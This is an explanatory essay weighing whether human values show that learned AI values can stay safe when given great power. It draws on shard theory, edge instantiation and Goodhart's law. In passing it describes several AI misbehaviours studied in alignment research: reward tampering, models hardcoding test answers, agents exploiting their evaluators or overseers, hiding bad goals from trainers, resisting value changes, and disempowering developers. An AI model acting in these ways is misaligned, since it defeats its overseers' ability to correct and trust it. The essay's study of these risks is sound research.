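# Human values as evidence that learned values can be safely given power

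## The claim, and what would count as an existence proof

AI alignment studies how to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to. A modern AI system gets its goals from training, not from engineers writing them line by line. Many researchers fear that goals learned this way will be slightly wrong, and that slightly wrong goals become very dangerous in a system too powerful for anyone to correct.

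One reply to this fear starts from human beings, who have *learned values*. They come to care about things through experience and reward. Nobody wrote those goals into them directly, yet many people turn out decent. The claim is that learned values can stay decent through *empowerment*, a large increase in an agent's ability to shape the world, up to a point where nobody can check it. If the human case supports this claim, a machine that learns its values need not become dangerous when it becomes powerful.

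Suppose a woman who grew up with dogs and loves them gains the power to remake whole ecosystems and outmaneuver any government, and nobody can stop her. The dogs would probably do well. She is unlikely to wipe them out, and it would be very strange if she filled the galaxy with microscopic objects shaped like dogs' faces. Defenders of the claim expect this to hold however much power she gets. They are less sure that it holds for everyone, since many people would ruin themselves by tinkering recklessly with their own minds.

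### The worry the claim answers

The microscopic faces are a variation on an old exchange, which the article *Edge instantiation* recounts. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the problem of giving AI good values, suggested building systems that aim to make humans smile and learn this goal from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known pessimists about AI, replied that such a system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, because the plan that produces the most things resembling smiling faces makes each one as small as possible. Hibbard's goal put no limit on size, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme.

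*Edge instantiation* is the name for this tendency of a strong optimizer to satisfy a stated goal in an extreme form its designers did not want. An optimizer is anything that searches through possible plans for the one that scores highest. Patching the goal helps less than one would hope. In another example from *Edge instantiation*, someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, and because its score rises with every bucket of water, it floods the workplace. The designer then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, but the agent builds helpers, which build more helpers, and these flood the workplace. Next, the designer tries a score of 1 for four buckets or more and 0 for anything less, so that extra water earns nothing. But a crowd of helpers refilling the cauldron would raise the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, which raises the expected score, so the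 agent still prefers that plan.

A closely related idea is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once somebody optimizes for it. The blog essay *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* quotes Garrabrant and Manheim, who describe the effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between the intended goal and its proxy. In *Extremal Goodhart*, a measure tracks what people want in ordinary cases but not at the measure's extreme values. For example, sweetness was a fair guide to nourishment when ripe fruit was about the sweetest thing around, but it is a poor guide in a modern shop, where the sweetest thing is a bag of sugar.

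Power matters because it brings new options. A system that has learned to value smiles may at first be able to get them only by making people happy, so it appears to work as intended. Later it gains other ways to get them. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the stronger claim that practically every choice is extreme for a superintelligence, much as almost everything a person can eat today would have been extreme for their distant ancestors. A *distributional shift* is a change from the conditions in which an agent learned to conditions it has not met. An essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats becoming highly intelligent as itself a drastic shift of this kind.

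The claim about human values also depends on how people acquire them. In *reinforcement learning*, a *reward* is a signal that makes a learner more likely to repeat whatever came before it. A program that starts by pressing buttons at random in a video game can learn to play well this way, with points, for example, as the reward. People are born with *reward circuitry*, the brain systems that signal reward and so shape what a person learns to want. When a friendly dog greets a child, this circuitry responds, and the child seeks out dogs a little more often, until after some years she cares about dogs.

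Training can also produce *inner misalignment*, a mismatch between what a training process selects for and what the trained agent ends up wanting. The standard example treats natural selection as the training process. Selection favored *inclusive genetic fitness*, an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting copies carried by relatives, but it produced people who use contraception. Such a mismatch can benefit others. If the dog lover refuses a drug that would give her endless pleasure while her dogs starve, she is misaligned with her own reward circuitry, and her dogs are better off.

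### The three-property test

An existence proof is an argument that something is possible because a real case of it exists. In 1850, birds were proof that something heavier than air could fly, and they gave engineers a working mechanism to study. But they didn't show how hard it would be to build a flying machine. They also didn't show that a machine weighing a ton could fly, because no bird lifts anything close to that weight, though the aerodynamics turned out to allow it.

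Applied to values, the full claim needs one case with three properties.

1. The holder learned its values.
2. The holder then gained great power, ideally so much that nobody could check it.
3. The result was safe.

The claim requires a single case that has all three properties, L, E and S. Finding one case with L and S and another with L and E is not enough. Some animals fly and some weigh a ton, but it does not follow that there is a flying animal that weighs a ton.

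Individual people have the first property and often the third, since most live without killing or enslaving anyone. But they lack the second, because they live under laws, among others of roughly equal strength, and with reputations to lose. Absolute rulers come closer to having the second, but Stalin shows that the third does not automatically accompany it. No human has yet held power that was secure, unlimited and lasting. Even Stalin needed the cooperation of many people, had rivals to fear, and eventually died.

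Humanity as a whole is a better candidate for the second property. Its members learned their values, and no other species can check what they do. But humanity is not one agent. Its members constantly check each other, and some of its good behavior may come from that. The third property is also harder to judge, because it depends on whom humanity has been safe for. How people treat each other is evidence about relations within the group. To judge how the group's power affects those outside it, we have to look at other species, and whether humanity has been safe for them is disputed.

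So no single case plainly supplies all three. The dog lover seems to, but she is a thought experiment, and we can only predict that she would behave well as ruler of the world. Basing that prediction on actual people requires a further premise, that values that are safe at ordinary levels of power remain safe as power grows. A decent person of ordinary means is already strong evidence if this premise holds, but otherwise shows only that learned values can be safe in someone whom others can stop. Most of the disagreement over the human case is about this premise, even when the argument appears to be about evolution or neuroscience.

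### How strong a claim

People who appeal to the human case make different claims. The most modest is that *some* human would be safe with vast power. One such person would refute the view that no learned values can survive being given power. But the claim is of limited practical help, because nobody knows how to identify that person beforehand.

A bolder version of the claim is that *most* humans would be safe. An existence proof can't establish this, because it is a claim about frequency. Even if most people would be safe, a group of them might not be. Suppose 95 percent of people would be safe, and twenty people, picked at random, each gain enough power to destroy everyone else. The chance that all twenty are safe is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. The true share may also be lower than 95 percent. Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*,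 a research note he describes as rough, that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, and that future AI systems will, in expectation, live up to those standards better than a randomly selected human would.

The version of the claim that matters most for engineering is that a *similar training process* would produce a safe AI. Quintin Pope defended the research program behind it on the podcast AXRP (2023). Pope is a leading researcher in shard theory, an approach to alignment that draws on how people form values within a lifetime. He thinks the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same process that forms them in people, because he believes human values have many features that may matter but that nobody has thought to list. TheRLHF-style alternative is not needed to see the point, which resembles copying a painting without knowing which of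 its features matter. A photograph reproduces the colors more exactly than a human copyist can, but it has none of the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint. A copyist who repeats the process that made the original reproduces at least some of both.

Daniel Filan, the host, objected that a camera gives much finer control over whatever you can measure. Pope conceded that the analogy fails there, but answered that alignment has no equivalent of the camera, because nothing except deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has come close to producing capable systems. He also holds that people, like deep learning systems, learn mostly from prediction and reward signals. If he is wrong about that, copying the process would be much harder than it sounds.

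This engineering version does not simply build on the other two. It could be true even if most people would make terrible rulers, as long as some would be safe and researchers could learn why, because an AI's designers do not have to copy the average person. It could also be false even if nearly everyone would be safe, because human decency might depend on something in the brain that AI training leaves out.

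### What "safe" means

People use two standards of safety, and confusing them causes a good deal of misunderstanding. On the *minimal standard*, a powerful agent is safe if it does not kill or subjugate others. On the *demanding standard*, it is safe only if it goes on to produce a very good future.

Pessimists about AI often use a standard even lower than the minimal one. The MIRI essay says that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". It would accept a powerful AI that did some crucial piece of engineering with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but says that current methods do not meet even that standard.

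The demanding standard applies when people imagine handing over control permanently. MIRI separates two projects. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so that it can run everything without letting people stop it. The second is to build a *corrigible* AI, one that lets people correct it or shut it down even though its goals differ from theirs. The essay calls both unworkable at present, for different reasons. The first kind of AI has to meet the demanding standard because nobody will be able to fix its mistakes, while a corrigible AI only has to meet a much lower one.

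An agent can pass either test and fail the other. A ruler who harms nobody but leaves behind a dull, stunted civilization passes only the minimal standard. A sincere utilitarian with unlimited power might conclude that the best possible future converts all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure. This would kill everyone but produce a very good future by the utilitarian's own standards.

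The standards also differ in who can judge whether they are met. Victims can usually tell whether somebody is killing or subjugating them. Judging that a future is very good requires values, and so far all the judges have been human, which is a problem when human values are what we are evaluating. Even the dog lover is less reassuring in this light. Her story suggests that dogs would probably be safe under her rule, but it is little evidence of how she would treat cats or her neighbors.

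### The main positions

Shard theorists hold that how people learn values within a lifetime is the best available evidence about AI, and that these values carry over sensibly to new situations without driving people to extremes. The MIRI essay instead cites evolution, the one known case of an outer process producing a general intelligence, where humans did not stay aligned with what the process selected for. Other critics think people behave well mainly because they are too weak to get away with behaving badly. Others accept that human values are decent when pursued at ordinary strength, but expect them to diverge from one another and become unrecognizable when someone optimizes them hard. Another view is that human kindness depends on inborn social drives, so an AI without them could learn in a very similar way and still end up indifferent to people.

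*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, questions how much depends on the test. It grants that their concern has real force but denies that a safe AI must have long-term motivations that people would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. It applies this point especially to systems of intermediate capability, which today's alignment researchers are most directly responsible for making safe.

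## The case that human learning shows values can generalize well

In 2021, Alex Turner still thought people were too messy to teach researchers much about building safe AI. He changed his mind after adopting Quintin Pope's habit of approaching hard alignment problems by asking how people deal with them. The two developed shard theory together, and in July 2022 both argued that people are the best evidence we have on how a mind comes to have values. Turner explained why researchers should study people, and Pope argued that the evidence from people is encouraging.

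### Minds that care about real things

One open problem in alignment is how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Researchers chose diamond because it is easy to define, as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so they could set aside the difficulty of defining something as complicated as human welfare. The problem is still hard because the program must pursue actual diamonds rather than readings on its diamond detector, and must keep doing so when it learns new physics. If its goal is defined in terms of atoms and it adopts a theory without atoms, it may have no usable goal left.

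The proposed solutions started from an idealized mathematical agent, and Turner complained that no evidence had led anyone to start there. But some people do care about diamonds. Something in their lives and brains made them care, so an explanation exists even if nobody knows it yet. More generally, some process must have produced any mind that cares about real things, and researchers can study that process.

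One skeptic replied that people value diamonds as a scarce symbol of wealth, a status created by clever marketing, and that nobody values them for their chemistry. This is a fair objection to the example, and Turner came to regard the precise definition of diamond as a distraction. But the argument works better with dogs. Suppose one button makes a woman's dog miserable while convincing her that it is happy, and another makes the dog happy while convincing her that it is miserable. If she presses the second, she seems to care about the dog and not just about her own picture of it. A skeptic can say that she is still acting on her present estimate of how the dog will feel, but every agent has to act on its present estimates, so this doesn't show that the estimate is what she cares about.

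Turner wanted to understand how people learn values well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds, and then to adjust the process to get an AI that wants something else. He did not claim that learned values will probably work out in something smarter because they work out in people. He illustrated his view with a story about aliens who say they solved alignment long ago. They used crude reward signals to train some computers made of protein, and a few of the computers ended up with your values. The aliens have forgotten how they did it and can't promise that the method works at higher levels of intelligence, but they leave behind a few billion of the computers. Turner thinks any sensible researcher would drop everything to study them. The story doesn't address what would happen after the computers were given power.

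Human values might also be too complicated to understand. Turner thinks the evidence for this is weak, and adds that if people would develop quite different values without some special feature, researchers need to know about it. He is right about that, but studying people would then be worthwhile even if the results were terrible news for AI, so the case for doing the research is stronger than the case for expecting good results.

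### Which comparison to trust

Pope made the hopeful case in a reply to Nate Soares, who had warned of a "sharp left turn". This is a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend much further than before, while the methods that kept it well behaved stop working. Pope asked which known case should guide our expectations about such a system, and compared three relations:

- **Evolution to human values.** Selection for inclusive genetic fitness led, by a long route, to the values people have.
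- **Human learning to human values.** One person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings led to that person's values.
- **AI training to AI values.** An AI's learning process, reward function and training environment will lead to whatever it ends up valuing.

Researchers who want to predict the outcome of AI training can compare it to human learning or to evolution. Pope thinks human learning is a much closer match, because evolution acted on people's values only indirectly, through the genome, which helps build a brain that then learns. He restated the point in 2023 in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

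He also argued that a person's learning process, circuitry and surroundings "screen off" evolution. This is a term from probability. One fact screens off another when, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more about the outcome. If you know the genomes of a child's parents, for example, the grandparents' genomes won't improve your predictions about the child's. Pope's claim has the same form:

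P(values | learning process, circuitry, surroundings, evolutionary history) = P(values | learning process, circuitry, surroundings)

The equation is hard to dispute, since evolution has no other way to influence a living person. But it only helps someone who knows the middle terms. If nobody has sequenced the parents' genomes, the grandparents' genomes are still informative. Similarly, nobody has a full description of human reward circuitry, so evolutionary history is still a useful clue to what it contains. The equation also doesn't settle which case is the better guide to AI, because that depends on how closely AI training resembles human learning.

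Pope gave some evidence on AXRP that language models resemble brains. Researchers have recorded people's brain activity as they process text and then run the same text through a language model. A simple linear formula can predict the brain recordings from the model's internal activity, far better than it can from an untrained model's, and in some studies about as well as the noise in the recordings allows. But this evidence concerns how brains and models represent language, and they could represent it similarly and still have different values. One of Pope's critics pointed to programs that produce beautiful pictures on demand. Human illustrators take pride in their craft, but it would probably be wrong to infer that these programs do too. Pope answered that the brain is by far the most general learning system we can observe, and that AI systems will also learn from data that people produced.

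Another critic objected that the human comparison takes the reward circuitry as given. That circuitry barely varies between people, the critic argued, whereas AI developers first have to find a suitable reward function, and their search closely resembles evolution's. Pope replied that developers can train a system directly on human judgments or start from a language model.

He then gave rough numbers, which he described as not very deeply considered, for where our intuitions about how training shapes goals should come from. He assigned about 66 percent to human learning, about 4 percent to evolution, and the other 30 percent to economics, politics, microbial ecology, game theory and results in machine learning. These numbers are weights on sources of evidence and don't directly measure how likely an AI is to be safe. They are also from 2022, and direct evidence from AI systems presumably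 deserves more weight now than it would get as one of five fields sharing 30 percent.

### Billions of examples of one kind of learner

Part of the gap between 66 and 4 comes from the number of data points. Humanity evolved once, but Pope counts each of the billions of people as a separate data point, since each has a slightly different learning process, slightly different circuitry and a different upbringing.

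But people are far from independent data points. Suppose a share *r* of the variation in how learned values turn out lies between different kinds of learner, and the rest lies between members of the same kind. Then even an enormous sample of one kind provides only as much evidence about learners in general as 1/*r* learners picked independently. Nobody knows the true value of *r*, but if it is a tenth, eight billion people provide about as much evidence as ten independent learners, and if it is a half, as much as two.

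Pope concedes that people cover a small and restricted part of the range of possible learners, but replies that evolution covers even less because it is a single run. Human learning therefore still ranks above evolution as evidence about AI, but how far above depends mostly on how closely it resembles AI training, rather than on the number of people.

The billions of human examples are more useful for the narrower question of how much values vary among learners with nearly the same kind of brain. Human values vary a great deal, from those of people who devote their lives to helping strangers to those of people who torture them.

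### The dog lover at any level of power

Pope's central observation is that the values people endorse on reflection have a lot in common with the experiences they have found rewarding. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner worked, describes how this might happen. When a friend's smile brings a reward, the brain traces it back to the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and makes those thoughts more likely in similar situations. After enough repetitions, the person has a lasting inclination toward friendship. Shard theorists call such an inclination a *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in the contexts where it was reinforced.

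Pope gives the example of a dog lover who becomes too powerful to stop. He uses her to support the general claim that greater ability does not by itself make a person's values unrecognizable.

Pope's caveat is that the choice of person may matter, since many people would tinker recklessly with their own minds. This weakens his case more than it first appears to, because a person with unlimited power also has power over her own brain and so will face the temptation to tinker with it. If she carelessly damages her mind and stops caring about dogs, the dogs are as badly off as if her original values had been at fault. On AXRP he offered some reassurance, saying that people are usually kinder when they think about how they want to behave in the future than when they are caught up in a particular situation, and that *wanting* to stay good is much simpler than working out what goodness requires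 in each case. That may explain why she would try to protect her values, but she would still need the skill to do it, which nobody has had any practice in.

Pope claims that values have a predictable relationship to past rewards, not that people faithfully pursue reward. People keep acting on values they acquired earlier, like the dog lover who refuses the pleasure drug. Pope is glad of this, because a powerful AI that cared only about reward would probably seize control of its own reward signal.

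A critic replied with cases in which learned behavior and desires carry over to new conditions but the results are still troubling. Someone who grew up among trustworthy people and then moves somewhere dangerous may keep trusting strangers and become an easy target. A gay man who grows up in a hostile community may learn to present himself as straight until he can leave. His desires survive years of punishment, and he learns only to hide them. He is right to do so, but an AI with bad goals could respond to its trainers' disapproval in the same way, so the persistence of values under pressure is reassuring only if those values were good to begin with.

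The same critic doubted that the happiness of dogs is an ultimate goal for most dog lovers, and thought that with enough power they would drop it for whatever they had really wanted all along. A defender of Pope's view suggested replacing the dog lover with someone who loves her family, and noted that the value only has to last in some people. The dispute seems hard to settle, because whenever someone's values changed with power, the critic could say that the new values had been the real ones from the start.

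Others thought the dog example was too easy because evolution had already put compassion into human reward circuitry. Pope replied that reward circuitry can't contain compassion and can only reward actions that compassion probably caused. He called this a very dumb method that nevertheless works, and concluded that the problem can't be so hard. He added that if you slightly strengthened the circuits that reward someone for playing with dogs, you would get a person who likes dogs slightly more, not one who covers the universe with tiny dog faces.

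This is plausible for small changes to the strength of a reward, but an AI's rewards may differ from a person's in many large ways at once. The worry about edge instantiation also doesn't depend on stronger rewards, since Hibbard's smile-seeking AI could like smiles exactly as much as it did in training and still become dangerous. Even among humans, some differences in reward circuitry may matter a lot. One participant in the discussion suggested that such differences might leave a sociopath with very different values from other people after a similar upbringing.

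### People born blind

Pope's best evidence that values can survive a large change in the learner comes from people who have been blind since birth. They never receive the inborn rewards that depend on sight, and their brains use the visual cortex for other things. Evolution probably had no chance to build in a correction, because few blind people would have survived and had children in ancestral conditions. Yet they grow up with ordinary human values. Pope concluded that how values form can't be very sensitive to the details of the reward circuitry or the learning process.

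He later strengthened the argument on AXRP, where he said that infants probably have an inborn tendency to look at faces, and that this influences which values they learn. Babies born blind can't use it, yet they still come to care about people. He also said that people who have had only one brain hemisphere since shortly after birth behave much like everyone else.

Pope cited no measurements of blind people's values, though few readers would expect them to differ much from sighted people's. It is less clear how much blindness changes the process by which people learn values. A blind baby still hears its parents' voices, feels their touch, and enjoys being warm, fed and comforted. It grows up in the same sort of family as a sighted child, learns the same language, and hears the same praise and blame. So the evidence suggests that people can learn the same values in several ways and can do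 without one of them. The evidence would be much stronger if people came to care about others without any inborn pleasure in company, or without a human upbringing. Evidence from blind people can't settle the separate dispute over whether human kindness could develop without such inborn drives.

### What engineers learned from birds

Researchers before Pope and Turner had asked whether the mechanisms behind human values could make an AI safe. According to one critic, many of them concluded that the mechanisms wouldn't extend to a far more powerful agent. The shard theorists replied that nobody can tell yet, because researchers don't know exactly why some people care about others, or about animals. They gave bird flight as an example of something whose principles also work for far heavier machines.

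They gave a similar answer to a critic who called it naive to hope for empathy in an AI that had not evolved under the pressures that produced empathy in people. They said the same reasoning would imply that airplanes can't fly, since airplanes didn't evolve to fly. The Wright brothers did not have to repeat the evolution of birds because they could observe birds.

The history of aviation supports part of this reply, because engineers learned something real from birds but later had to discard much of it. According to *Mechanics of Bird Flight*, attempts to copy flapping flight failed, sometimes fatally. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, and engineers succeeded by separating the two, using fixed wings for lift and a propeller for thrust. The propeller has no equivalent in birds, as Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* points out. Designers did copy the shape of birds'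 wings, and almost all aircraft had wings with a hollow underside until near the end of the First World War. These wings were reasonably efficient at low and moderate speeds, but they caused a lot of drag and were too thin to hold strong supports.

They could do this because they knew what they were trying to achieve. They could measure lift and thrust separately, and anyone could see whether a machine left the ground. With values, it is much harder to know which parts of the human process are essential and which, like flapping, are not. If human values have important features that are missing from everyone's list, as Pope suspects, nobody can tell which parts of the process are safe to leave out, and anyone who copies all of it is doing what the builders of flapping machines did.

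The shard theorists also see promise in how much people differ. Picking the best person out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, the equivalent of halving the field ten times. If so little selection takes you from an average person to an exceptionally good one, they argue, then whatever produces human goodness can probably produce more of it. But the tallest person in a thousand is also much taller than average, and it doesn't follow that human growth could produce someone ten meters tall. We would also have to pick the person by how they behave with ordinary amounts of power, and the person who scores highest on that measure might not be the safest one to empower (extremal Goodhart).

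### How the argument has changed

By 2023 Pope was describing shard theory's contribution more modestly. On AXRP he said it shows that prediction and reward are the kind of training that can produce real values, so AI developers are not doomed from the start. He didn't think the theory alone could establish much more. It can't rule out bad values, because "some humans are evil" and the theory has to be true of them too. The rest of his optimism came from how stable human values seem to be and from what he knew of deep learning. He doesn't think people are born as blank slates. His starting guess for any human trait is that genes and environment matter about equally, with genes working largely through the reward circuitry.

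He also admitted that the theory mostly explains things we already knew. One of his examples is that people are not generally anxious around tall sunflowers, which fits the theory because no inborn reward or punishment is tied to them. Explaining a fact everyone already knew is a much weaker test of the theory than a successful prediction would be.

The theory has more trouble with values that people reach by thinking. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience and found that its emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning. But the theory doesn't address top-down influences, which may make a person's values less tied to the situations in which they were learned. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave his own veganism as an example. He turns down meat because of an abstract moral view, not because he dislikes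 the taste. Pope called him unusual and suggested that people learn a preference for consistent principles, which can lead them to extend moral concern even to fish.

If that is right, some of the most admirable cases of human values generalizing depend on reflection as well as past rewards. Reflection is also the part of human psychology that Pope would prefer not to copy. A person can think about moral philosophy and adopt a completely different morality without any outward sign. Pope considers this a bad property for an AI, and was glad that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, changed its internal settings only when developers trained it on material they could inspect.

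Soares had warned that abilities would extend further than good behavior, but Pope also argued that the opposite is more likely. He said nobody knows which twenty proteins would be the first step toward building molecular machines, but everyone knows that such machines shouldn't take people apart. Filan objected that some skills, such as learning well from experiments, help in many fields, so abilities might spread quickly too. Pope agreed that AI systems would become better at learning from data, but said they would still need fresh data from each new field, and that people could use the same data to check their plans. Pope's example about molecular machines shows that moral judgment can extend to situations far beyond anyone's technical skill. But a murderer could make the same judgment, and people fear that a powerful agent will also know what is right and not care.

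## Why several competing learned values might not push toward extremes

An agent that knows what is right but doesn't care about it is most frightening if it pursues one other goal without limit. Shard theorists doubt that learning produces agents like this. Pope's interview on AXRP opened with the question of whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". People look more like the mishmash, and shard theory is a proposed explanation of how they got that way and why having many desires might keep them from extremes.

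### How rewards build competing influences

A reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, but Turner, writing as TurnTrout, pointed out in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that those thoughts need not be about reward. If you go out for pizza with friends and enjoy a bite, the reward might strengthen the thought that seeing your friends will be fun, the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, and the routine for taking out your wallet. If you had instead been thinking about how strongly the pizza would activate your reward circuitry, the reward would have strengthened that thought, and you would have become slightly more like someone who pursues reward for its own sake.

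In a follow-up essay, Turner pictures a shard for candy as a few thousand small rules. One makes a person grab candy in front of them, another makes them plan to get candy when they are hungry and some is obtainable, and another makes their mouth water at the word "candy". Someone who lost the mouth-watering rule would still value candy. Turner concludes that a value can have many small flaws and still work.

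Shards also affect which plans a person makes. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) describes a hypothetical boy who has just acquired a desire to work hard. His friends are talking about a video game before school, and he predicts that if he stays he will daydream through math class. His interest in games favors staying. His desire to work hard counts against staying and makes him look for a way to leave, so he asks one friend about a homework problem and walks off. Turner calls these pushes for and against plans "bids", and a strong enough bid against a plan works as a veto.

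### Why a learner might not pursue its own reward

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot eventually learns what the button does. Turner argues that it still has no reason to press the button itself, because its decisions come from habits about trash, and pressing would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor. He thinks people usually avoid hijacking their own reward circuitry for the same reason. Some theorems guarantee that a learning program ends up maximizing reward, but only under conditions that don't hold in the real world, where anything that tried every possible action would soon die.

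Pope added that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. The person holding the button could therefore still be in danger.

Turner wrote mainly about learning methods that adjust behavior directly, without planning from a model of the world. Critics objected that people do plan this way, at least for important decisions, and may aim at reward more directly than he allowed. In 2022 he thought an AI system would learn about reward too late for reward to become a main motive, but a language model has already read about reward before anyone starts rewarding it. In a later essay he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it. He cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, toward rewriting its own reward function,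 which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Models cheat on tasks much more often, for example by writing code that contains the answers to the tests. This shows that training can reinforce behavior nobody wanted, which is a problem whatever the motive. Turner is right, though, that such cheating doesn't show a desire for reward.

### Acting from a value and optimizing an evaluation

Turner and Garrett Baker, in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), compare two ways a mother might get her son to take school seriously. "Value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well, while "evaluation-child" cares only about doing whatever his mother would *evaluate* that way. At first they act alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher, and that plans involving the gym teacher get slightly higher ratings. Once he is much smarter, he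 finds that writing certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, so he writes them. Value-child has no reason to look for such a plan, because writing strange symbols isn't hard work.

Evaluation-child's problem is an extreme case of the *optimizer's curse*, which is that the plan with the highest estimated value tends to be overrated. Suppose all plans are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-rated of three plans will be overrated by about 0.8 points on average, the highest-rated of a thousand by about 3.2, and the highest-rated of a million by about 4.9. Errors of this size are manageable, but bell-shaped errors like these wouldn't produce a rating of 10 million. If plans can contain anything, including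 persuasion aimed at the evaluator, a wide enough search will find errors much larger than any real difference between plans.

Turner and Baker are about 95 percent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reaches a similar view of AI helpers that oversee another AI system. The system is more likely to exploit a helper whose output it is trained to improve than one whose output has little to do with its goal, and the risk also depends on how capable the system is.

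Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. He might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner accepts this, but says value-child makes such errors only by accident, while evaluation-child looks for them.

One critic asked how the mother would produce value-child. She might instead get a boy who values difficult work for its own sake and enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. His value is slightly wrong, even though he isn't deceiving anyone. This seems to be the right objection to raise. Turner's contrast removes one way for an agent to go wrong, but somebody still has to instill the right values, and Turner agrees that a superintelligent agent that cared mainly about something irrelevant, and not about people, would be fatal.

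### Two dogs or a town full of kennels

Suppose the dog lover also cares about her family and her neighbors, and is choosing between two plans. Each plan has a score on each value.

| Plan | Dogs | Family | Neighbors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep two dogs | +4 | +3 | 0 | +7 |
| Turn the town into kennels | +9 | −8 | −7 | −6 |

If she cared only about dogs, she would build the kennels. None of her three values is a preference for moderation, but with all three she keeps two dogs, because the kennels would take up space, money and quiet that she needs for her other values.

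This result depends on adding the scores. In one account of how the lamprey, a jawless fish, makes decisions, brain regions bid for control of its muscles and the strongest bid wins outright. If the dog lover decided this way, she would build the kennels, because +9 is the strongest bid in the table.

Her choice also depends on the weights. If dogs counted 3.6 times as much as they do here, the plans would tie, and if they counted any more, she would build the kennels. Engineers have the same problem when they train a language model on several reward models, programs that each score one aspect of its writing. According to *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, they have to search for the weights that best match a trusted evaluation, which nobody has done for the dog lover.

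A more serious objection is that nothing so far limits the dog score. Suppose she thinks of a much larger set of kennels that scores +1,000 for dogs, while her family and neighbors still score −8 and −7. The total is 985, so she builds them. Ten more values that each score the plan at −10 would only reduce the total to 885. The negative scores might grow with the kennels, since losing a continent is worse than losing a town, but having several values doesn't guarantee that they will grow fast enough.

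Turner and Baker themselves give a similar example, in which an agent has a humanlike diamond shard whose strength always rises with the number of diamonds the agent expects to own. If the agent searches all possible plans for the one that activates this shard most strongly, they expect it to choose objects that trigger its concept of a diamond more strongly than real diamonds do.

### What else the argument needs

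One remedy is to cap each value's influence. The kennels beat the two dogs only if they score more than 22 for dogs, enough to offset objections of 8 and 7 and exceed the two dogs' total of 7. Any cap below 22 protects the moderate plan in this example. In general, the cap on a value has to be low enough for the other values to outweigh it when it favors something terrible.

The ceiling also has to apply to every value. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers giving AI systems the things they want that take few resources to provide. The main risk it identifies is that, once those wants are met, an AI that also wants to disempower its developers could concentrate entirely on doing so. Similarly, if the dog lover is content with two dogs and a happy family but has a faint, unlimited desire for garden gnomes, she may spend everything she has left on gnomes.

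An influence can also be limited to certain contexts. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself and isn't already there, his other values will lead him to stay away. But good influences can be limited in the same way. If the dog lover cares about her neighbors only when she can see them, her concern won't lead her to reject a plan she makes alone in her study.

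Ceilings don't help against a plan that fools the evaluation. Suppose no value can score a plan above +10, but a plan that would help nobody is described so persuasively that she would give it +10 on all three counts. It would score 30 and easily beat the two dogs. Turner and Baker make this point about evaluators with a maximum rating of 1, which many bad plans would probably also get. So the agent must also not want to search for such plans.

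In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner explains why learned values might not push toward extremes. You could search for the plan that your future self would rate as the best possible time with friends, but you can predict that the search would leave you daydreaming about your friends instead of seeing them. Because you want to see them, you don't look for that plan.

But one part of a mind can mislead another. Turner's example is someone who wants a gold laptop and tells herself that buying it will help people by stimulating the economy. The dog lover could likewise persuade herself that the kennels will bring jobs to the town. If this changes the neighbors' score from −7 to +7, the kennels score 8 and beat the two dogs by a point, without any score going above 9.

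### Whether people have these features

Many human desires fade once people satisfy them, as hunger does. The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) question whether people convert their options into a common currency of value at all. They propose that people compare options only in light of particular goals, and that these comparisons depend on rank. If so, a score of +1,000 matters only for the rank it gives an option. The kennels rank first for dogs and second for both family and neighbors, so they lose a simple majority vote among the three by two to one, however large they are.

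If ranking keeps people moderate, it may also make them inconsistent. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Walasek and Brown apply it to a single person's goals and conclude that it severely limits how rational individual decisions can be.

The evidence that people avoid fooling themselves is mixed. Turner thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He admits that some people value reward strongly for its own sake, and calls this the strongest remaining evidence that a learner can come to do so.

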